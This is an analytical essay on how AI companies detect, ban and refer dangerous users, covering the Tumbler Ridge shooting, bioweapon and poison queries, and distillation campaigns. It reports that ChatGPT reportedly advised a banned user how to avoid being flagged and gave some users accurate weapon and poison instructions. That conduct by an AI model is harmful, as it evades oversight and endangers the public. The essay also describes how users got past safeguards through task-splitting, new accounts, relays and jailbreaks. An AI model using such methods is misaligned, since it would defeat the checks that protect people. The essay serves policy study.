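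In a Russian case, the individual requests were even less suspicious. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. The goods, likely for Russian government and defence customers, included magnetic sensors, parts for solar panels used in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The business also included a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit.

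The manager used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European products despite trade restrictions. The emails to suppliers disguised the buyer as an employee of an unnamed research organisation. A filter that checked a single email would have only what looked like an office worker's price enquiry to assess. Anthropic says this kind of misuse is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

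The conversations as a whole were much more revealing, because the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that explained how the company would get around European trade controls. Anyone who read the emails and the briefings together would have understood the scheme. The case is therefore a good argument for examining an account's whole history, although a lone attacker buying laboratory equipment would not write such briefings.

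### Whether open malice marks an amateur

If Anthropic is right that open malice often marks an unsophisticated actor, filters that catch open threats will mostly catch the less capable people.

One of Anthropic's surveillance cases shows how hiding malicious intent can help an actor get past safeguards. An Iranian actor, GTG-30006, used Claude to develop software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over smaller sessions.

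But the same actor made both the open and the disguised requests, so the two kinds don't separate amateurs from experts. Asking openly is better described as a poor tactic, which people may drop once they learn that it doesn't work. A company that refuses an open request but leaves the account running may be teaching its user to be more careful.

The Russian procurement manager is a more direct counterexample. The manager hid their location from Anthropic, hid their customers from suppliers, and ran a complicated chain of intermediaries, but described the evasion of trade controls to Claude in plain language. The propagandists who had ChatGPT edit their status reports were similarly open with the chatbot. Organised and well-funded actors can be very open when they use a model as an office assistant.

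The five biological cases can't show whether open threats tend to come from less skilled people, because none of the scientists stated a harmful aim. Anthropic's wider records might, but they would still leave out anyone who hid well enough to escape notice.

Hidden intent also isn't evidence of sophistication. Hiding a motive can take no skill, since anybody can claim to be a student, and most people who express no malice have none. Suppose that among 1,000 people asking advanced biology questions, four amateurs openly want to hurt people and one expert secretly does. Anthropic's claim would be true of this group, but after the company banned the four amateurs, the expert would remain among 996 people who all sounded harmless.

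In some cases, even the user may have no malicious intent. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who later defected to the United States, described scientists who learned the programme's real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. If such a scientist used Claude today, even completely honest answers about their work would mislead an investigator.

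Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also reviewed the report before publication, gave The New York Times a similar warning. She said that AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate. The Soviet example suggests that some of them might not know their research was a cover.

### The attackers these cases leave out

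All five biological cases involve working scientists, mostly with state support. Many experts worry more about people without scientific training. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Seventy percent thought that AI either already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier to entry for less-skilled actors and states.

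This concern has some historical support. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Very few people with the relevant skills seem to want to kill strangers, and people who do, such as mass shooters, usually lack those skills. A sufficiently helpful model could give them some of the skills they lack.

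The five scientists were already skilled, and nobody has shown that they intended to cause harm. Catching them is therefore only indirect evidence of whether Anthropic could catch a novice who planned to kill people. It does show that Anthropic can investigate complicated biology and recognise when it is dangerous, which would be useful in both kinds of case.

In some respects a novice should be easier to catch. Anthropic designed its biological classifier for novices, and someone without training would probably need more help and ask more revealing questions. But the report describes no novices. Perhaps none tried, or the classifier stopped them so routinely that Anthropic did not consider them notable, or some got through unnoticed. The published cases fit all three explanations, and only the first two are reassuring.

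A planner might also live in a country where Anthropic offers Claude. The regional restrictions gave the company a reason to ban all five scientists while it was still unsure about their motives. Somebody in Ohio or Manchester who asked the same questions would not have broken those restrictions. Anthropic could still ban them under its rules against developing weapons, but it would have to decide that the research was too dangerous to support, even though nearly everybody who asks such questions is a scientist or a student. None of the five cases shows how well Anthropic makes that decision.

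## What companies did after flagging a dangerous user

A company that flags a worrying user has to decide whether to ban them and whether to tell anyone outside the company. Two cases at OpenAI give some idea of how a company decides. In one, OpenAI banned a user months before she carried out a school shooting. In the other, it banned people who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI didn't alert the police in either case, and the public learned of both from journalists, not from disruption reports.

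### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) puts the number of dead at eight, excluding the attacker. Less than two weeks after the attack, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gave the police figure of about 25 injured. In December, The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) gave 27, which is probably closer because early counts are often provisional.

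In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Staff then reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police or another authority. They banned the account but made no referral, because OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

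| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI flags, reviews and bans the attacker's account without telling the police |
| After the ban, date not public | She opens a second account |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting |
| 20–21 February | News organisations report the June ban |
| 24 February | Canadian ministers meet OpenAI |
| 26 February | OpenAI writes that it would now refer the account to the police |
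| 21 September | British Columbia announces that it has filed its lawsuit against OpenAI in California |
| 24 September | The magazine Mother Jones describes the contents of both accounts |
| 18 November | OpenAI asks a US federal court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting |
| 3 December | A judge orders the release of most of the chat logs |

Bloomberg's "eight months" is approximate. O'Leary doesn't give the day of the ban, so the gap between the ban and the attack was between just over seven and just over eight months.

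OpenAI's staff seem to have found it difficult to decide whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and management decided against alerting the Canadian police.

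The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected its review team's advice, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the deaths. These allegations had not been proved or tested in court when the province sued (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI maintains that the case fell below its threshold, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has told the town he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police.

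### One hit and one miss

Because the police identified the attacker without OpenAI's help, the company could check whether it had already noticed her.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker, out of hundreds of millions of users, more than seven months before the attack, and human reviewers had taken the flag seriously enough to ban her. This is evidence that OpenAI can recognise violent conversations. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI can detect careful users, because she had described shootings to the chatbot over several days without hiding much.

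OpenAI did worse with the attacker's second account. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that it discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

Mark Follman of Mother Jones says he has read significant portions of the attacker's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes what he found. From the second account, the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, and it reportedly advised her how to avoid being flagged again. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got around the refusals. The accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious. On the day of the attack, she reportedly asked about the timing of past school shootings.

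Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. If the account was never flagged, the filters missed conversations at least as alarming as the ones they had caught in June, and better filters would help. If it was flagged, OpenAI had another chance to act and didn't take it. In that case, it would help to make better decisions about flagged accounts.

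The details warrant some caution because the magazine's September article doesn't describe its sources, as The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes. The judge ordered OpenAI to release most of the logs on 8 December, but not the conversations about weapons and explosives, so other people should soon be able to check much of the article. The logs will show what the attacker and ChatGPT wrote, but they may not show how OpenAI's filters classified it.

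On the evidence so far, OpenAI's staff examined this user closely months before the attack but may not have looked at her conversations in the last days before it.

### A looser test for telling the police

When OpenAI banned the first account, its threshold for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to the spokesperson cited by The Decoder. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if the company discovered it today.

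OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

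The imminence requirement therefore remains, and it fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly. The attack was at least seven months away when OpenAI reviewed the account. Even if the reviewers had known that this user would kill people the following February, a strict reading of "imminent" would have ruled out calling the police. OpenAI must now be reading the word more loosely, since it says it would refer the same account today.

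The looser reading matters even more for biological attacks, which can take months to prepare. A company that waited for signs of an imminent attack could miss the period when its information was most useful.

It is also unclear when OpenAI loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote in late February that the company had started working on them with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. Her letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If the new criteria were in force by January, such a review might have led to a referral in time. Repeating it after every policy change would take little work compared with screening all users, and it would be particularly useful against people whose plans take a long time.

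OpenAI also promised Canada direct contacts between the company and the police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. Those thresholds affect how many conversations human reviewers see.

Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises another Wall Street Journal report, which found that OpenAI used to refer only 15 to 30 cases a year to the authorities, typically. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities more often, while the company's legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. With hundreds of millions of users, 30 referrals a year is fewer than one for every six million people. That number alone doesn't show whether credible threats are very rare on ChatGPT or the threshold for referral was too high.

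### Questions about poisons and pathogens

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Its findings came from current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026). ChatGPT patiently gave some users instructions at about the level of a high school student. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which US law did not require it to do (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026).

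Accounts of the Journal's report differ on when the questions were asked. Pearl places them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* and the Korean newspaper article *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026) describe a longer period that began that summer.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, which makes the total less alarming, because a poisoner might kill a relative or a colleague but would rarely cause mass deaths. The company said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to get harmful biological information. It said it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real. If it followed that policy here, it must have decided that none of these hundreds of users met that standard.

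That may have been correct. As 이 reports, nobody has confirmed whether the users were preparing a crime or testing the chatbot. Not everyone who asked a dangerous question got a detailed answer, and the number who did is not public. One user who asked about making a toxic substance reportedly suggested using it to harm their family. The remark seems to deserve a closer look, even though people who test chatbots sometimes invent a story. Without seeing the conversation, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss it.

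This episode supports both readings of the disruption reports. OpenAI evidently noticed hundreds of people asking about some of the most dangerous subjects. They may include the untrained people missing from Anthropic's five biological cases, so OpenAI's detection may cover more kinds of user than the published cases suggest. But OpenAI detected some of these users only after the model had answered them. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5, its main model at the time, as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

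Once a user has a workable answer, one of the few useful steps left to the company is to tell someone who can investigate the user in person. So the decision not to refer anyone is more serious here than if ChatGPT had refused every request.

### The case for a high threshold

Most people who discuss violence with a chatbot aren't planning any. OpenAI's April statement mentions users who ask about the news, express fear or anger, or write fiction. Because dangerous users are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless people, and a company with a low threshold for reporting users would report many of them to the police.

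After a mistaken referral, police may turn up at the home of someone who is mentally ill or just writing a crime novel, and a company employee will have passed on private thoughts that the person never meant anyone to read. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police mistreat people. A company that refers cases readily has to decide which governments it is willing to help.

Frequent referrals to the police could also make users less open with chatbots. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs distressed users to crisis services and people they trust. A user who expects a police visit for disclosing violent thoughts may keep quiet. They would then miss that help, and the company might not notice them. If the police receive thousands of weak tips, they will probably take every tip less seriously, including the few that matter.

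None of this is unreasonable, and the staff who argued for privacy may have been trying to protect a great many harmless people. The public hears about missed referrals much more often than about the thousands that companies were right not to make.

### The case for a low threshold

The company sees only part of the evidence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI made its decision "based on what we could see at that time", which was one person's conversations. The police may know that the same person owns guns, has threatened a classmate or has worried a doctor. In an invented example, an attack has a starting chance of one in a million, the conversation makes it 1,000 times as likely, and the police's information makes it another 100 times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance becomes about one in ten. Either piece alone would leave it at one in a thousand or lower, which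 may not be enough for either side to act on. If a company waits until its own evidence is conclusive, the police may never be able to combine it with theirs.

Referring someone by mistake is also usually easier to put right than failing to refer an attacker. The police can apologise to a novelist.

A simple formula can compare the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is planning an attack, and q the probability that a referral would prevent it. Let L be the harm the attack would do, and c the harm a referral does to an innocent person. A referral does more good than harm on average if p × q × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently, if p is greater than c ÷ (qL + c).

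Suppose a school shooting does 10,000 times as much harm as a mistaken police visit, and a tip has a one in ten chance of preventing the shooting. The company should report to the police any user with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. That is much lower than most people's idea of a credible threat. People who value privacy more, or who doubt that the police would achieve much, will get a higher threshold from the same calculation.

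The shooting was not catastrophic misuse, since even if every injury was serious, the deaths and injuries totalled fewer than the 50 in California's law. For an attack a thousand times as harmful, the formula's threshold for a referral falls to about one in a million. In the earlier invented example of ten planners among a billion users, each person the filter flagged had about a one in 10,000 chance of being a planner. That chance is too low to justify a referral for a suspected school shooting, but it is a hundred times the threshold for the larger attack.

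No police force could investigate all 100,000 people in that example, though, and q would fall sharply if a company tried to refer them all. It is more practical for a company to set a low threshold for closer internal review and a higher one for contacting the authorities. OpenAI's process works roughly this way. How well it works depends on how many reviewers the company assigns, and on whether they can recognise a dangerous biologist as reliably as a dangerous teenager.

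Timing matters in the formula only because it affects q, so an attack doesn't have to be imminent. For a slow project, an early tip may be more useful than a late one.

### What the police could do with a tip

A tip is useful only if somebody can act on it. After a referral in June 2025, Canadian officers might have visited the attacker, spoken to her family or school, looked into her access to guns, or asked for a mental health assessment. Weichel quotes OpenAI's own argument that the lawsuits belonged in British Columbia because the shooting involved the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. A referral could have alerted the people responsible for each of these.

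Officers might also have found nothing to act on. Describing violence to a chatbot is not necessarily a crime, and the police can't spend seven months watching everyone who does it. The province's claim that a call "could have" prevented the deaths is plausible, but nobody can show that it would have.

McIntyre reports that one plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI should have given a warning, citing a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. The plaintiff says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison is imperfect, and the difference matters for policy whatever the court decides. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before breaking a confidence, whereas OpenAI's reviewers were reading the messages of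 somebody they had never met.

To report a possible biological threat, a company would need to know of a specialist agency that could assess it, because most local police stations have nobody who could tell a worrying question about a virus from an ordinary one. If the agency took the tip seriously, it might have months to check whether the person had laboratory access or had tried to buy equipment. That could make a biological attack easier to stop than a shooting by somebody who already has a gun. But it would be harder to decide whom to refer, because a conversation about how a virus evades immunity might be a student's homework and is less obviously disturbing than one about shooting people in a school.

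### Flagged users the public did not hear about

OpenAI's February 2026 disruption report covered scams, influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". It came out in the same month as the Tumbler Ridge shooting. By then, OpenAI had banned the attacker and, if the Journal is right, had begun to receive the questions about weapons and poisons.

The gap may have innocent explanations. OpenAI says its case studies show how threat actors combine AI with tools such as websites and social media accounts, which a lone user asking ChatGPT questions wouldn't illustrate. An individual also has a stronger claim to privacy than a propaganda network, and describing a dangerous biology question could help someone else ask it. But these cases are also the most likely to embarrass a company, because it had the information and told nobody, or because its model gave a dangerous answer. Readers can't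 tell how much each reason contributed.

OpenAI has resisted some efforts to get more information. It refused British Columbia's request for the chat logs, according to the province's attorney general, and later argued in court that they should stay sealed. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has also gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits, which give it legal reasons to say little, and it did share the second account with the police. But the details that would show whether its detection worked on that account may become public only if a court requires it.

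Press coverage is also selective, because journalists look for failures. If OpenAI referred 15 to 30 people a year, some of those tips may have prevented violence. If a tip did prevent a shooting, there would be no lawsuit and probably no newspaper story, and the police might never know whether the person they visited would have carried it out. Judging OpenAI's referrals from Tumbler Ridge alone would be as misleading as judging its detection from the cases it chooses to publish.

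## Whether a ban stops the actor

The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around a ChatGPT ban by opening a second account. Organised groups do the same with thousands of accounts, and some keep another model ready for requests that Claude or ChatGPT would refuse. A ban is therefore most effective against people who can't easily get a new account and have no good alternative model.

The reports can make bans sound more final than they are. Anthropic counts the rocket cell in Yemen among the operations its bans shut down, but it also has evidence that the cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit that doesn't rely on Claude. The bans presumably ended the cell's use of Claude, at least for a while, but its members could go on designing rockets.

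### Back within days

The platform that served virologists in barred regions shows how quickly an operator can recover. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the affected AI companies. A company could probably have done little more. The operator regained access to Claude within days. Within weeks the operator was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

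Companies that Anthropic caught copying Claude also came back. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). All three appear again in the September report. Anthropic says MiniMax had set up, behind a shell company, its own reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

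These cases can't show how often banned people return, because Anthropic can report only the returns it notices. Someone who gives up after a ban and someone who comes back unnoticed look the same to the company. A developer that sees few returns may have effective bans, or it may be bad at recognising people it has banned before.

### What relays and zero data retention hide

Someone who signs up for Claude directly has an email address, a payment method and a conversation history that investigators can examine. When someone uses Claude through a reseller's relay, the developer sees the relay's payment cards and servers, often in a permitted country, but not the customer's name. If the developer bans one of the relay's accounts, the relay can move its customers to another, and they may not notice.

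The developer can often still read a relay's requests, which is how Anthropic could pick out one customer's orthopoxvirus application. Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store requests. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this because they handle confidential information. An automated filter can in principle still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can go back and read earlier ones. The Russian procurement scheme would have been much harder to recognise without that history. A relay that also has zero data retention hides both who the customer is and what they asked before. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering its most advanced biological capabilities safely.

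Moonshot's customers were hidden even more thoroughly. Some thought they were using the company's own model, Kimi, but Moonshot silently forwarded some of their requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera footage tracking a single person. Anthropic could ban Moonshot's accounts, but this customer had no Claude account to ban. The forwarding also happened to let Anthropic see misuse by people who had chosen a Chinese model.

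### How much unauthorised use gets through

The distillation campaigns give the best available figures on how much people can use Claude when Anthropic is trying to keep them out.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
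| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 used over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and they are minimums because they leave out traffic it didn't trace to these companies. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

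Anthropic's earlier count for Alibaba was 28 million, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic had accused Alibaba by late June, when Osmonbekov (2026) reported that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation. The count may have risen because Alibaba kept extracting responses, Anthropic found exchanges it had missed, or the two figures cover different periods.

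A careful person working alone would probably find bans harder to evade than Alibaba did. Alibaba could afford thousands of accounts, and losing some of them was a business expense. One person probably can't build such a network, but they might buy access from somebody who has built one.

In other ways the lone person has an easier task. Copying a model takes a huge number of answers, while someone planning an attack might need a few dozen. Alibaba also added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic has built classifiers specifically to detect this kind of extraction. Someone planning an attack would have no reason to repeat a phrase millions of times. Blocking half of Alibaba's requests would have made its training data much smaller, but a planner who lost half their requests might still get the answer they needed.

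Splitting traffic among many accounts can make a large campaign look ordinary. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude. If it had spread them evenly over the 5,380 accounts in its network, each account would have sent fewer than six requests a day. A per-account request limit wouldn't catch that. Anthropic says it looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network and tries to trace them to one organisation, so that it can ban them together.

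Thousands of accounts with false identities were using Claude at the same time, so an account is weak evidence of who is using it. This also applies to the lone planner, who could return after a ban for little more than the price of another account if a new identity is cheap.

Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or access from a barred country, and it bans those who fail. This makes it harder for banned users to return, but a cautious first-time abuser may show none of these signs and never be asked to verify. The check may also fail to stop someone using a stolen API key, because the key's legitimate owner might pass it. To exclude careful abusers, a developer would need to verify identity before giving access to its most dangerous capabilities, and keep checking that the approved person is the one using them.

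### Moving to another model

A banned actor may not need to return. In February OpenAI noted that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, and the Chinese operator of the "cyber special operations" apparently went ahead with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help.

This can make detection harder, as the virologists' platform shows. After the bans, its developer tested whether requests that Claude normally rejected now went to more permissive models, and counted any that reached Claude as a failure. Anthropic had originally found the platform through a blocked request. Once such requests went to other models, the filter was less likely to produce another lead, even though the same people were still asking the same questions.

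Some actors had alternatives in place before Anthropic banned them. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for choosing targets and suppressing air defences, and at one point changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the software to a model they ran on an internal network. Banning the Claude accounts could not disable that model, though Anthropic doesn't say how capable it was.

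### How far behind open-weight models are

An actor who loses access to Claude or ChatGPT could switch to an open-weight model, and the best of these are a few months behind proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day on which a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

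Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public tests. If so, the longer gap is a better guide to how far behind open models would be on new problems. Overall, three to ten months is a reasonable estimate of the lag.

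The figures for hacking fall within that range. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. Earlier in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and another open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model released four months earlier.

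AISI cautions against generalising from its cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different. Scores also leave out the labs' unreleased models, but that matters little here because a banned user couldn't have used them.

Open models may lag behind proprietary models by less in the help a harmful user can get from them than in ability, because a proprietary model may know more but refuse to answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small example, a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded two of the four at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5, which had also answered. On subjects that a filter blocks, a weaker model without the filter can be more useful, though one question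 and one judge can't establish which models are better at biology.

Developers can also train open models to refuse, but users can often undo this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and accuses it of copying, so they have an interest in the comparison. But AISI also found that the safeguards on the earlier open models hardly impeded its tests.

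A company can't ban anyone from using a copy of a model on somebody else's computer, and it can't recall the copy if the model turns out to be dangerous. Some users will still rely on a hosting service, which could monitor them if it chose to. People who want to use their own hardware may have to wait longer for a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

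Bans, filters and monitoring by the leading companies therefore mostly delay misuse. If the lag of three to ten months held and applied to biology, somebody banned in December 2026 could have an open-weight equivalent of today's public models between March and October 2027. That delay could outlast a short-lived plan but not a state weapons programme. It could also help defenders a great deal if they used it, for example, to repair software or improve the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material.

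Distillation may shorten the delay. Anthropic's research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this danger, and its report doesn't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from copying. But if the effect is large, failing to block distillers would also help people who never use Claude.

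### What a ban still achieves

Bans still interrupt work and force the actor to find a new identity, payment method or supplier. The virologists' operator recovered within days, but was technically skilled and had customers to serve. Someone with less skill or money might give up. The North Korean malware group that Anthropic caught before it sent its first prompt abandoned its two remaining accounts, although it could have continued elsewhere.

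The untrained attackers who worry many experts may be among the people most likely to give up after a ban. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker came back even though no hacking group was supporting her. An ordinary account ban is probably a serious obstacle only to someone who is not very determined.

Restrictions can also push actors towards worse tools. Zhipu's staff first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but eventually gave up because its safeguards degraded their attacks. They switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This shows that strong safeguards can protect a particular model, but also that an actor looks for the least protected of the good models, so the second American company's defences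 mattered as much as Anthropic's.

A banned actor's return can help investigators. By following the virologists' operator after the May bans, Anthropic learned that the chikungunya project had gone further than a grant application. It might not have learned this if the operator had moved entirely to an open model. For a slow biological project, such information could be more useful than a few days' interruption, provided the company passes it to someone who can act on it.

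### Bans that reach other companies

A ban would be harder to evade if other companies recognised the banned person. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information on threats, model weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use this information to profile threat actors and improve their monitoring.

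The companies do use this channel. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The Forum says in its progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and that this helped them make their models safer. But neither of the Forum's publications gives an example of one member banning someone because of another member's warning.

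The threat reports contain better examples, such as the tip from Meta that led OpenAI to the "No Bell" operation. Anthropic also told other AI companies about the dating-app network, which had used their models to suggest replies and edit images. Anthropic doesn't say what those companies did next.

A hypothetical example shows why sharing warnings could matter. Suppose a banned person tries four other companies, and each independently has a 30% chance of recognising them as dangerous. The chance that at least one lets them in is 99%. If a warning raises each company's chance of recognising them to 80%, the chance that at least one lets them in falls to 59%, so a determined person would still get through more often than not. If a fifth company with an equally good model received no warning and checked nobody, the person could always use that company's model.

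No Chinese developer is on the Forum's list of participants, and a warning can't stop somebody from running an open-weight model on their own computer. The agreement may also be better suited to catching people who distil models than people who quietly plan to misuse them. The threats it covers include attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and a biologist with a valid account and a plausible reason for asking might be doing neither.

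Companies have reasons to be careful about what they share even where the agreement applies. The Forum points out that firms share less when they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or losing ground to competitors, and its members also have to comply with antitrust law. Warnings about suspected planners can also be unfair. If a company mistakes a vaccine researcher for a threat and the others act on its warning, the researcher could lose access to every leading model at once. That risk would be smaller if the company asked the others to look closely and decide for themselves.

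## Blocking dangerous requests before they are answered

Most bans come after a model has given some help. A filter can block a person's first dangerous request, even if it arrives through a stolen API key or a reseller's relay. Filters therefore matter much more than bans for stopping someone who needs only a few answers.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a useful test case because it differs from a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, only in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

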